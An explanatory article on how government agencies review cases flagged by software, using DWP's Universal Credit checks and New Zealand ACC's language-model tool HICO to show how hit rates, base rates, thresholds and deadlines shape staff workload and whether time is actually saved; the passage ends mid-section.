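# Human review of AI-flagged cases in government: workload, deadlines and whether time is saved

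## How a flag-and-review process works

Government agencies handle more benefit claims, applications and records than their staff can read closely, and many now use software to pick out, or "flag", cases for a second look. An official examines each flagged case before the agency refuses, stops or changes anything, a step known as human review or a "human in the loop". The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) distinguished flags from decisions in October 2026, when it began asking banks to flag benefit recipients' accounts. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, it told the public that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

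Agencies are under pressure to screen claims because they receive so many and lose money on some of them. The American agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 people to protect the programmes from fraud, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions overpaid an estimated 8.5% of its spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, in 2025-26, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

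Agencies often expect such tools to save staff time, but each flag also creates a task for someone, sometimes with a deadline. New Zealand's accident insurer, for example, gave staff 72 hours to review each flag while trialling a tool that it put into full use in June 2026.

### One claim, from screening to appeal

DWP's checks on Universal Credit advances include most of the steps that a case can go through. An advance is a payment that a new claimant can request before the regular payments begin. DWP provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024-25, according to the fairness assessment in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Since May 2022 the department has screened requests with a machine-learning model, a program that finds statistical patterns in old cases and applies them to new ones. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*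 (2025) describes the steps in these checks.

The model scores each request by its estimated probability of containing fraud or error. A score above a threshold produces a flag, and a lower threshold would produce more flags. The flagged request joins a caseworker's queue, and DWP withholds the payment until the caseworker has dealt with it. How long that takes depends on review capacity, the hours per week that qualified reviewers can give to flagged cases. Utilisation is the review hours demanded divided by the review hours available. An office with 40 reviewer hours and 50 hours' worth of new flags each week has a utilisation of 1.25, so its queue keeps growing.

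The caseworker reviews the relevant information, including extra evidence that the claimant has to find and send in, and then approves or rejects the request. DWP does not show the caseworker the score or reveal that the model made the referral. It also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests. These measures are meant to limit human bias, including automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it failed to flag.

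A flagged request that turns out to be sound is a false flag. The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged cases that really have the problem. The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that reviewers reject or change. A hit rate means little without the base rate, the share of all screened cases that have the problem. Using a control group, DWP found the model around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection. The absolute numbers are small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's top official telling MPs that its staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years.

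DWP feeds the outcomes back into the model, so a reviewer's mistake can affect later scores. If DWP refuses an advance, the claimant can ask again. Most benefit decisions can lead to more work later, because the claimant may complain, ask the agency to reconsider or appeal to an independent body. This later work counts as rework when it results from an error that review missed. A tool can also produce shifted work, which it removes from one person or office and creates for another. Claimants have some work to do in any case, because they have to look for documents after a referral. The National Audit Office reported that this burden falls disproportionately on claimants aged 45 and over and on non-UK nationals, because the model refers them more often than the confirmed fraud among them would justify.

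### Why agencies keep a person in the process

An agency could save all the review hours by acting on the score without human review. Michigan's unemployment agency came close to this between 2013 and 2015, when its MiDAS system sent automated messages to tens of thousands of residents, accusing them of wrongfully taking benefits. More than 1,000 of them declared bankruptcy. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement over false fraud accusations against 3,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

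Preventing that kind of harm is one reason to keep a human reviewer, and in many places the law requires one. Someone must also be accountable for the decision. When DWP hired a contractor to help review Universal Credit claims, the contractor's agents had to hand over every case that required a decision about entitlement, because they had no authority to decide on the minister's behalf.

Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that in nearly half of the 2022 refusals in the US food-assistance programme (SNAP), a person had made the wrong decision or proper notice was not given.

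### Selecting, sorting and drafting

Martin and colleagues rank the possible uses of AI in unemployment benefits by how much each is likely to influence the outcome. Text recognition is near the low end and fully automatic decisions are at the high end, with summarising, grouping similar cases and flagging suspected fraud in between. This ranking suits their question of how much legal protection each use needs. The effect on staff time depends more on whether an official would have handled the case anyway.

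Some tools select cases for a review that would not otherwise happen, as in DWP's Targeted Case Review. DWP selects Universal Credit claims already in payment, either by simple rules or at random. An agent gives the claimant two weeks to provide evidence, interviews them by telephone and arranges a correction if the payment was wrong. The programme began in February 2022 with seven agents. By 2024-25 it had about 6,000, who completed 923,630 reviews that year, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department is now testing a machine-learning model to help choose the claims.

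Other tools sort cases that staff would have to handle anyway. The provincial council of Gipuzkoa, in Spain, uses one for incoming documents. The system routes a document automatically when its confidence in the classification is high, sends it to an officer for one-click approval when confidence is medium, and leaves it to the usual manual process when confidence is low. Do Nascimento, in *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, calls this design sensible but has reservations about the people whose documents are processed more slowly.

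Tools can also help the person who decides by drafting or summarising text, translating a letter, or finding the relevant pages in a long file.

A hypothetical office illustrates how each use affects the workload. It receives 1,000 claims a week, and fully examining a claim takes an hour.

| Use of the tool | Weekly staff hours before | Weekly staff hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting: the office used to pay every claim unexamined; now the tool flags 50 for examination | 0 | 50 |
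| Sorting: officials must examine every claim; the tool picks out 600 simple ones that need only half an hour | 1,000 | 700 |
| Drafting: officials must examine every claim; a summary spares them 15 minutes of reading and takes 5 minutes to check | 1,000 | 833 |

The selecting tool adds 50 hours of work however accurate it is. A better model would change only what those hours yield. Sorting and drafting can reduce the hours, but they may not. If the summary took 20 minutes to check, the office would need 1,083 hours, more than it used before.

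Selecting cases for review can still save staff time later if acting early prevents a bigger job. DWP has a model that identifies child-maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's own estimate that the project keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and has saved staff time equal to 49 full-time employees.

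### Time saved compared with what

An agency could truthfully report different time savings for the same tool, depending on what it compares the tool with. Suppose that 50 of the invented office's 1,000 claims contain an error, a base rate of 5%, and that the selecting tool has a hit rate of 20%, so its 50 flags uncover 10 of the errors. Compared with no review, the tool adds 50 hours of work. Compared with random selection, it saves 150 hours, because officials would have to examine about 200 randomly chosen claims to find 10 errors. If the office already had simple rules with a hit rate of 15%, the tool would save only about 17 hours. Compared with a full examination of every claim, it saves 950 hours but leaves 40 errors in place.

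In practice, hit rates and base rates may not count the same errors. Targeted Case Review had a hit rate of 20% in 2024-25, while DWP found something wrong in 24% of the claims it sampled at random for its annual statistics. The targeting looks worse than chance on these figures, but DWP told the National Audit Office that the two exercises are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. This objection is fair, and it also shows how much a base rate depends on what counts as an error. In the same year, DWP overpaid 9.7% of Universal Credit spending, a much smaller share than 24%, because many errors involve little money.

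According to the department's equality analysis, however, targeting finds more error, by around 12 percentage points. Readers cannot reconcile that figure with the published hit rates without knowing which claims it covers and how error was defined. DWP uses a cleaner design for advances, in which caseworkers review random and flagged requests together without knowing which is which.

### Four measures of time

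A claim about time saved needs a unit as well as a comparison. Hours per case is the length of one review. Hours per problem found is that length divided by the hit rate, so if each review takes an hour and 20% of reviews find a problem, staff spend five hours for each problem found. Total staff hours also depend on how many cases the agency decides to review. The applicant's waiting time is counted in calendar days, including those when nobody works on the case.

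These measures moved in opposite directions in Targeted Case Review. According to National Audit Office figures, the average agent went from 0.57 reviews a day in 2023-24 to 1.07 in 2024-25, so the working time per review fell from about 1.8 days to 0.9. The hit rate also fell, from 24% to 20%, so the working time per incorrect claim found fell by a smaller proportion, from roughly 7.3 days to 4.7. Over the same period, the workforce doubled from 3,039 full-time equivalents to 6,061.

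An average waiting time can hide long delays for some people. For advances, DWP found that a referral by the model delayed payment by a median of one day compared with automatic approval, but some claimants could still have waited much longer. Do Nascimento argues that a tool can speed up 80% of cases and slow down the other 20%. For example, if 100 applicants each waited 10 days before, and afterwards 80 wait one day and 20 wait 20 days, the average falls from 10 days to 4.8 while one applicant in five waits twice as long. He recommends that agencies also publish the 90th percentile of waiting times and the age of the oldest open case. His article is an opinion piece and offers no data on actual queues, but both numbers are easy to collect.

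### How common the tools are, and how few governments measure them

The best international count of governments using AI comes from the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a chapter of its Digital Government Outlook. Of the 36 member countries surveyed, 35 used AI in at least one area of government, 31 used it for internal processes and 27 used it in public services. In 15 countries, officials used generative AI to write reports or summaries to inform decisions. The survey covers all types of AI, including chatbots, and doesn't count flagging tools separately. It describes 2023 and 2024, and use has probably spread since.

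Only 10 of the 36 countries reported any study of the financial or non-financial impact of an AI use case, before or after its introduction. Yet half of the 36 said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings, and the OECD questions what that evidence is. Even an agency that measures savings may not know its costs. DWP estimates that the advances model prevented £4.4 million of overpayments over three years, but it has no figure for what the model costs to build and run because it cannot separate this from its other spending on data analytics.

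Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey. American states have a strong motive to buy such tools, since a new federal law makes states with error rates above 6% in food assistance pay part of the benefits' cost. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems. In Michigan, a senior health department official told state senators in March 2026 that an AI tool had checked 17,500 food-assistance cases in three months, which he called a massive improvement on what a person or a team could do in a year. He said the tool had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 case reads. He compared only the number of cases read. To calculate the effect on staff time, one would also need to know how many hours officials spent following up the results and what share of the potential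 errors proved to be real.

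## New Zealand's accident insurer and its 72-hour reviews

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) insures people against injury regardless of fault, and in return they give up the right to sue. It supports more than two million injury claims a year. People who cannot work because of an injury can receive weekly compensation for lost earnings, which ACC may suspend under section 117 of the Accident Compensation Act if they are no longer eligible. ACC uses a tool called Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes (HICO) to find claims it might suspend.

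Most of the public information about HICO comes from internal documents that ACC released to RNZ, the national broadcaster, under the Official Information Act. Bradley (2026) reported their contents in November 2026 in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants*. In one document, ACC set the goal of the trial, which was for the model to "correctly identify claims that can be suspended quickly by the clinical advisors".

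ACC was under political pressure to reduce the number of people on long-term compensation. According to ACC's *Turnaround plan to deliver better outcomes for injured New Zealanders*, the number receiving weekly compensation for more than a year had grown by 114% in a decade, to about 24,500. Around 65% of them had non-serious injuries such as sprains and fractures. ACC warned of a funding gap of NZ$26.3 billion by 2030 if the trends continued, and it planned to use more "advanced analytics and clinical triage" to find people who might no longer be eligible before they became long-term claimants.

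### From the claimant's file to a clinical advisor

ACC began the trial in October 2025 with a narrow group of claims. To qualify, a person had to have a bruise, sprain or strain, have received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days, have had a high-tech scan in the past six months, and hold a current medical certificate showing they would remain unfit for work. ACC left out complex claims, severe injuries, injuries from surgical mesh, birth injuries to mothers and "sensitive claims", which arise from sexual abuse or assault.

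For each eligible claim, HICO processed the medical notes, correspondence with health providers, scan results and transcripts of "recovery check-in" conversations between the client and a case manager. The tool runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, inside ACC's cloud data platform. ACC instructed the model to label each claim "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". ACC controlled the number of flags by changing these instructions and its selection criteria, much as DWP could by moving the threshold of its advances model.

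A "suspend" result produced an "Auto Alert" task for a case manager. Staff had to mark the task as high priority and review the claim within 72 hours. The case manager could then refer the claim to a clinical advisor, who assessed whether the covered injury still explained the person's symptoms.

It is not clear from Bradley's account whether the 72 hours applied only to the case manager's review or also to the clinical advisor's. If they applied to both, ACC would need clinical advisors free at short notice. The deadline could also make other clients wait longer, because a case manager who does a HICO task first has to put off theirs.

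ACC has had trouble before with handing work from one employee to another. In an earlier reorganisation, it moved case managers' administrative tasks to dedicated staff to free up time. A 2023 review found that creating a task sometimes took about as much effort as completing it (RNZ, 2024). HICO avoids some of this effort by creating the first task automatically, but the case manager still has to open the file, form a view and decide whether to involve a clinical advisor.

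ACC also wrote the referral question in advance, which probably saved a few minutes each time. The advisor was asked whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the covered injury, which is fairly neutral. But ACC also told staff making a referral to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes that the two are unrelated before the advisor has answered.

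### Three versions of the model

ACC tested three versions of HICO before choosing one. The first was much too aggressive, but published accounts differ on how to count its errors. Bradley gave a figure of "roughly 80 percent" in a sentence about both HICO flagging claims for possible suspension and human checkers later finding that the flags were false. The figure could mean that HICO flagged 80% of the claims it screened, or that 80% of its flags were false. News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bradley's article, says that this version flagged roughly 80% of claims and that most of those flags were false. News Wire had no separate access to the documents, so its summary can't confirm which reading is correct.

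The difference affects how much credit ACC's later changes deserve. If 80% of the flags were false, the first version had a hit rate of about 20%. Reviews with HICO later led to a recommendation to suspend in 23.5% of cases, so ACC would mainly have reduced the number of flags and made each one only slightly more reliable. If HICO instead flagged 80% of the claims, and nearly all of those flags were false, its hit rate improved a great deal.

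The second version flagged far fewer claims. ACC chose a third, which it described as more "balanced". This version flagged about half of the claims selected for screening, so case managers would receive about 50 high-priority tasks for every 100 people who met the trial's criteria. A version with fewer flags would have required fewer reviews but might have missed more of the claims ACC wanted to find.

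HICO flagged half of the eligible claims, so much of the selection came from the eligibility criteria. An ordinary database search can find people with a sprain, a recent scan and at least 70 days of payments. To measure what the language model adds, ACC would need to compare the flagged claims with a random sample of claims that met the same criteria. Neither Bradley nor News Wire reports such a comparison.

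### Fewer reviews for each recommendation to suspend

Clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15% of cases when staff reviewed claims manually, and in 23.5% with HICO. That works out to about 6.7 reviews per suspension recommended before HICO and 4.3 with it, a reduction of 36%.

Bradley concluded that the model is "much better and faster than staff" at finding such cases. The percentages offer some support for "better", but they don't measure time. If reviews of HICO's flags took 57% longer than manual reviews, staff would spend as many hours on each recommendation as before. Reviews could also have become shorter, for example because the tool picked out simpler claims. ACC has not published the time per review for either case managers or clinical advisors.

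Even if reviews take equally long, the effect on total hours depends on how many reviews HICO replaced. ACC says the tool flagged roughly 2,100 claims between June and November 2026. If the trial's rate of 23.5% still held, about 490 of these flags would have led to recommendations to suspend. The table compares that workload with three things ACC might have done without the tool.

| What ACC might have done without HICO | Manual reviews | Reviews with HICO | Effect of HICO |
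|---|---|---|---|
| Kept reviewing until it had about 490 recommendations | 3,290 | 2,100 | 1,190 fewer reviews |
| Reviewed the same number of claims | 2,100 | 2,100 | No change |
| Reviewed 1,000 claims | 1,000 | 2,100 | 1,100 more reviews |

Only the first of these possibilities saves review time, and it seems the least likely. ACC's aim in the trial was to "increase the percentage" of section 117 decisions, and its published goals did not include reaching a fixed number of them with less work. If staff would have reviewed 2,100 claims anyway, using HICO would have produced about 180 more recommendations to suspend from the same number of reviews. That might reduce spending on compensation, but it would not free any staff.

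HICO may save time at an earlier stage, because it finds claims for review that staff would otherwise have to look for manually. Michael Frampton, ACC's deputy chief executive for service delivery, made roughly this argument in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026). He said ACC has always reviewed active claims and called the tool "just a more efficient way of identifying claims for those reviews". He did not say how many hours the search used to take, and without that number nobody outside ACC can tell whether the time saved outweighs the time spent on extra reviews.

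The saving is easier to see in an older ACC system that accepts straightforward new claims. The system automatically accepted 1.18 million claims in its first year, according to ACC's *Request for business rules and framework for cover decisions*. It cannot decline a claim, according to ACC's *How we assess claims*, and staff assess the complex ones. Each automatic acceptance therefore removes a decision that an employee would otherwise have made, whereas HICO adds a task on a claim that ACC is already paying.

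### How far the comparison can be trusted

The rise from 15% to 23.5% is the best evidence in HICO's favour, but it could have causes other than better selection. The claims that staff reviewed manually may have included people who had never had a scan, or differed from the trial claims in other ways, in which case the eligibility criteria could explain part of the rise. Clinical advisors may also have recommended suspension more often because case managers sent them the leading question about incapacity. The case managers also knew that an alert meant the tool had picked out the claim. DWP guards against this in its advances checks by mixing in random cases and hiding which requests the model referred.

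The number of reviews behind each percentage also matters, but the published figures don't include it. Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 8.5 percentage points with 100 reviews in each group, but would be very unlikely to with 500. ACC warned that the trial had low volumes in some age bands, which suggests that at least some comparisons were based on few people.

A recommendation to suspend can also be mistaken, because the clinical advisor may misread the file or the file itself may be wrong. Warren Forster, a lawyer and researcher who represents ACC claimants, says that a sprain on the record can hide an undiagnosed injury. He told RNZ that most of the clients he had represented after recent suspensions overturned the decision with medical evidence, although this could take months. Their cases show that some suspensions were mistaken, but they cannot provide an error rate for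 all suspensions, because people who find a lawyer are likely to have stronger cases than those who do not.

In its plan for 2026/27, ACC wrote that 73% of formal reviews indicate that it makes the right decisions. These reviews are claimants' challenges to all types of decisions, including many that had nothing to do with HICO. The figure also leaves out people who accept a wrong decision without challenging it.

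The share of HICO cases that ACC later reversed would be useful to know. If ACC had reversed one suspension in five, for example, staff would have done 5.3 reviews, not 4.3, for each suspension that lasted, and would also have had to deal with the disputes. HICO could still require fewer reviews per lasting suspension than manual selection, unless reversals were much more common among the claims it flagged.

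ACC has not published the reversals, the share of reviews completed within 72 hours or the cost of running the tool. In October 2025, the month the trial began, Jones (2025), a member of the public, asked ACC for the results, error rates and costs of all its AI trials in a request titled *Comprehensive Inquiry into the Use, Deployment, Governance, and Future Plans*. The website that hosts the request later listed ACC's response as "long overdue".

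### In full use from June 2026

ACC told RNZ that HICO had been "fully operational" since June 2026. As in the trial, it screens only minor injuries such as sprains and strains, but it now covers people who have received weekly compensation for 50 days or more, down from 70. ACC excludes sensitive claims, mental injuries, serious injuries and long-term service claims. People at 50 days are earlier in their recovery than anyone in the trial, so the 23.5% may not apply to them. ACC has not said whether the 72-hour limit still applies.

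Bradley's article gives two totals for the claims flagged since June, 2,177 and 2,117. Frampton later rounded the number to 2,100. That is between 80 and 105 flags a week, depending on when in June the tool went live. Walton's article, published a week after Bradley's, describes HICO as "used on a trial basis", which is hard to reconcile with ACC's earlier statement.

According to Frampton, half of the flagged claims led to no change. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements, but he could not say how many claims had each outcome. If the trial's rate held, suspensions would make up a little under half of the claims that changed, but the true share could be much higher or lower.

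The hit rate depends on which of ACC's descriptions of HICO is used. If HICO is meant to find claims that deserve any kind of adjustment, as Frampton said, about 50% of its flags were correct. If it is meant to find claims that staff can suspend, as ACC wrote in the trial documents, a flag that leads to more rehabilitation is false, even if it helps the claimant. Either way, staff spent time on around 1,050 reviews that changed nothing, though some may still have been useful as checks.

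ACC has also argued that the tool's reach is small. Frampton compared the 2,100 flags with the 105,000 new claims for weekly compensation that ACC received in 12 months, or about 2%. That percentage is a fair measure of HICO's place in the whole scheme, but a poor guide to how likely HICO is to flag a particular person with a sprain who has been off work for two months, because most new claims never meet the criteria. In the trial, HICO flagged about half of the claims that met them.

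### The dispute over the tool's purpose

Forster's main objection is to what ACC used the model to find. He accepts that technology could help identify missing diagnoses, treatment or rehabilitation, but says "ACC is effectively selecting people to exit". He made a related criticism during the trial, in RNZ's *ACC's use of AI to help decide who gets help shocks advocate* (2025). He argued that a person whose record shows a sprain but who has been off work for years probably has something else, such as a slipped disc, a torn tendon or mental distress. When a tool detects an odd record like this, someone still has to find out the reason.

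This affects staff time as well as fairness. An advisor may need only the file to decide that the recorded sprain should have healed. Finding out what is actually wrong may require another scan, a specialist's opinion or a long conversation with the claimant. If ACC measures success by how quickly advisors can suspend a claim, it has little reason to record the longer investigation as part of the review, and staff may have to do that work later if the claimant disputes the decision.

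ACC denies using HICO to cut costs by suspending claims, and mainly cites human review in its defence. Michael Dreyer, the deputy chief executive for technology and data, said that "any recommendation for suspension is an action taken by a case manager" and that a review can also lead to extra rehabilitation or financial support. In its privacy assessment, ACC argued that people who stay on compensation longer than they need to risk losing the job they had before the injury. Frampton said that every client can ask for a review of ACC's decision.

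There is no evidence that HICO suspends anyone by itself, and Forster agrees that the human decision is an important safeguard. Dreyer says the tool makes no recommendations, but one of its three possible outputs in the trial was "suspend". ACC's goals for the trial support Forster's account of its purpose. They included more suspensions and a larger share of claims on which advisors took some action, and Bradley reports no separate target for finding people who needed more help.

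Forster also said that thousands of clients may not know that AI played a part in their suspension. On ACC's figures, "thousands" is too high for the period since June, because about 1,050 flagged claims led to any change, and some of those people received more support. The trial would add others, but ACC has not said how many. The concern is still reasonable, since ACC's own risk review recommended making more information public.

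That review, done by ACC after the trial, identified several other risks. The model could produce false statements or become less accurate as real cases moved away from the patterns it had learned. Staff could rely on it too heavily, and outcomes could be unfair to Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand. ACC's analysis found that the tool was fair across gender, age and ethnicity, but ACC planned a fuller check once it had more data. ACC also found that it had not clearly explained to staff how it was using the tool, which is a problem if human review is the main safeguard.

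In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, ACC promises human oversight throughout any use of such models and a review by its ethics panel before any large-scale use. But outsiders cannot examine HICO's instructions, because ACC blacked them out in the released documents, saying that it had to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage". The redaction makes some sense, because claimants or their doctors could tailor a medical note to avoid a flag, but it also prevents doctors and lawyers from checking whether the instructions reflect the legal test for suspension.

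### Suspension letters and staff numbers

HICO came into use during a steep rise in suspensions. ACC sent 17,310 letters suspending entitlements in 2021, 26,305 in 2024 and 54,139 in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 it sent 68,147.

The tool can explain very little of this. The number of letters doubled in 2025, but HICO was on trial for only the last three months of that year. Even if all of the roughly 1,050 claims changed since June had ended in suspension, they would equal about 1.5% of the letters ACC sent in the first ten months of 2026.

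Frampton said ACC sends the letters for several reasons, such as when a client becomes eligible for the state pension or when the injury is no longer why the person cannot work. More recently, ACC also began sending them to people whose medical certificate has expired and who have received a final payment. This change may explain part of the increase, but he gave no breakdown to show how much.

Forster attributes the rise to a politically driven change in how ACC treats claims. According to News Wire's *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total* (2026), he said that clinical advisors, usually physiotherapists, increasingly attribute a person's incapacity to a degenerative condition rather than the injury. If he is right, the same shift could have raised the proportion of HICO reviews that end in a recommendation to suspend. Anyone comparing these with older manual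 reviews would then wrongly attribute the effect of that shift to the tool.

ACC's staff numbers grew over the same period. Frampton said the corporation had begun adding hundreds of case managers three years earlier, after a previous model with less one-to-one support failed, and had increased its clinical services team's capacity by more than 30%. The turnaround plan for 2025/26 included another 285 claims management staff. MBIE's *External review of Accident Compensation Corporation*, which the government commissioned, had recommended that ACC build up its case managers' skills and simplify its processes.

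These reasons for hiring are unrelated to HICO, and the first of the new case managers arrived well before the trial, so the new staff should not be counted as a cost of the tool. But some of them may spend part of their week on its alerts, and a larger clinical team would make it easier to meet a 72-hour limit. An agency that introduced HICO without hiring anyone might find the same deadline much harder to meet.

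ACC hopes technology will reduce its need for staff. It wrote in the turnaround plan that relying on more frontline workers "isn't sustainable long-term", and it planned to use automated tools to make clinical advice more efficient and increase capacity. A year later it reported that weekly compensation had cost about NZ$250 million less than expected in 2025/26. HICO was in full use for at most the final month of that financial year, so apart from its trial, it can have contributed little to that difference. The figure measures payments to injured people, and ACC has published no equivalent for staff hours.

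## How many cases a tool flags, and how many flags are right

ACC has said how many claims HICO flagged after June 2026, but not how many of the claims it didn't flag deserved a review. Without that second number, nobody can tell what share of the claims that deserved a review HICO catches, or how many more reviews it would take to catch the rest. The number of flags and the share of flags that are right both follow from the share of all cases that have a problem (the base rate), the share of problem cases that a tool catches, and the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake.

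### From three rates to a workload

Statisticians call the share of problem cases caught the sensitivity, or recall, and the share of sound cases wrongly flagged the false positive rate. Let N be the number of cases screened, p the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The tool flags N × p × s problem cases and N × (1 − p) × f sound ones, which gives:

Flags = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

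Hit rate = (p × s) ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

The second formula does not include N, so an agency that screens twice as many similar cases gets twice as many flags with the same hit rate.

Suppose an agency uses a tool to screen 100,000 claims, 3% of which are wrong. The tool catches 70% of the wrong claims but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 2,100 of the 3,000 wrong claims, missing 900, and 9,700 of the 97,000 sound claims. Reviewers receive 11,800 flags, of which 17.8% are right.

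Most of the tool's flags are false, even though it classifies 89.4% of all claims correctly, because few claims contain errors. The agency has about 32 sound claims for every wrong one, so even a modest rate of mistakes on sound claims produces more false flags than right ones. Overall accuracy means little when errors are this rare, since a tool that never flagged anything would be correct for 97% of claims.

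At 90 minutes each, the reviews take 17,700 hours, or 8.4 hours per error found, assuming reviewers recognise every error in the flagged cases. If the agency used to review 5,000 claims at random, it spent 7,500 hours and found about 150 errors, or 50 hours per error. The tool is about six times as efficient per error but more than doubles the workload, so an agency that planned its staffing on the efficiency gain alone would be 10,200 hours short.

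The tool catches 70% of the errors by flagging 11.8% of the claims, so it finds about six times as many errors as random selection of the same number of claims would (70 divided by 11.8 is 5.9). Agencies often publish only this multiple. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, for example, was about three times as effective as random selection. A model could achieve that by flagging 1% of requests and catching 3% of the fraud, or by flagging 10% and catching 30%. The second would create ten times as many reviews.

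### The same tool at different base rates

A tool's hit rate can change a lot when an agency uses it on a different group of claims, even if the tool is just as good at telling wrong claims from sound ones. The table keeps sensitivity at 70% and the false positive rate at 10%, again with 100,000 claims and 90-minute reviews.

| Base rate | Flags | Hit rate | Hours per error, flagged claims | Hours per error, random claims |
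|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,600 | 6.6% | 22.7 | 150 |
| 3% | 11,800 | 17.8% | 8.4 | 50 |
| 10% | 16,000 | 43.8% | 3.4 | 15 |
| 24% | 24,400 | 68.9% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The hit rate rises with the share of claims that are wrong, but the tool's advantage over random selection shrinks from nearly seven times to less than three. When 24% of claims are wrong, random selection finds an error in about one review in four, so even a perfect tool could be only about four times as efficient. A high hit rate may therefore be due more to the number of wrong claims than to the tool's accuracy.

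An agency has to examine a random sample of cases to know its base rate, which also takes reviewers' time. DWP directly measures fraud and error in five or six benefits a year, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). For other benefits it uses an old rate or, if it has never measured the benefit, usually the rate of a similar one. A tool used on a benefit whose rate comes from a similar one has no reliable benchmark.

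Base rates also change over time. Fraud and error rose from 9.4% of Universal Credit spending in 2019-20 to 14.7% in 2021-22, then fell to 8.5% in 2025-26, according to the *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK government's official forecaster. These are shares of spending, not of claims. But if the share of wrong claims had fallen from 14.7% to 8.5%, the hit rate of the tool in the table would have fallen from 55% to 39%, even if it distinguished wrong claims from correct ones as well as before.

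### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more of the wrong claims but also flags more of the sound ones. Here are three possible settings for the original 100,000 claims with a 3% base rate. The strict and loose rates are also invented.

| Threshold | Wrong claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Flags | Hit rate | Review hours | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 3,140 | 38.2% | 4,710 | 1,200 |
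| Middle | 70% | 10% | 11,800 | 17.8% | 17,700 | 2,100 |
| Loose | 90% | 30% | 31,800 | 8.5% | 47,700 | 2,700 |

At the strict setting, the agency spends fewer hours than it did on 5,000 random reviews and finds eight times as many errors. The same tool can save or add review time depending on the threshold, which the agency can set based on the staff it has.

The last errors take much longer to find than the average error. Going from the strict to the middle setting, reviewers spend 12,990 more hours and find 900 more errors, or 14.4 hours per extra error. Going from middle to loose takes another 30,000 hours and finds 600 more errors, or 50 hours each, the same as random selection. On average, the loose setting still looks almost three times as good as random selection, because the easily found errors at the top of the ranking offset 20,000 reviews that are no better than chance. Before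 lowering a threshold, an agency should check the hit rate among the additional flags.

### Hit rates in Targeted Case Review

Many agencies publish a hit rate without the number of reviews it is based on. DWP has published both for Targeted Case Review, its programme for checking Universal Credit claims that are already being paid. The last column shows the hit rate DWP expected, as reported by the National Audit Office.

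| Year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect | Hit rate | Expected hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% | 34% |
| 2023-24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% | 25% |
| 2024-25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% | 24% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% | – |

Over the three years, about 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong, including about 736,000 in 2024-25. Agents averaged 1.07 reviews a day that year, so those 736,000 would have taken close to 690,000 working days if correct claims took as long to review as incorrect ones. Correct claims probably took less time, since the agent had no correction to arrange, but DWP has not published separate times.

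DWP aimed to have the equivalent of 5,930 full-time agents reviewing cases by March 2025, but concluded in 2023-24 that it could not recruit them alongside the work coaches and other staff it needed for a growing benefits caseload. It therefore hired the outsourcing company TP, formerly Teleperformance, which had around 2,600 agents on the programme by January 2025. According to the National Audit Office, TP had reviewed nearly 155,000 cases by March 2025 for around £42 million, or roughly £270 a case.

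There is only limited evidence that the hit rate fell because DWP lowered its threshold, reviewing claims further down its list of risky ones as it hired more agents. In 2024-25, agents did 721,500 more reviews than the year before and found 139,620 more incorrect claims. That is a hit rate of about 19% among the additional reviews, which is close to the average, whereas the rate collapsed in the invented example.

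A fall in the overall rate of overpayment could explain the lower hit rate just as well. Between 2023-24 and 2024-25, the share of Universal Credit spending that DWP overpaid fell by about a fifth, from 12.4% to 9.7%. The hit rate fell proportionally less, from 23.8% to 20.3% before rounding. New agents may also have missed errors that experienced ones would have found.

*DWP's targeted case review*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), says that the programme started with lower-risk claims from the pandemic that were still in payment. The first year still had the highest hit rate. DWP had suspended some of its usual checks during the pandemic to pay people quickly, so even the claims it considered lower-risk may have contained many errors.

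### Does targeting beat random selection?

Agencies usually defend a low hit rate by saying that random reviews would find even less. DWP has made this argument for Targeted Case Review, but its own random sample for 2024-25 found errors in 24% of claims, compared with the programme's 20%. However, the random sample counted errors as small as 10p.

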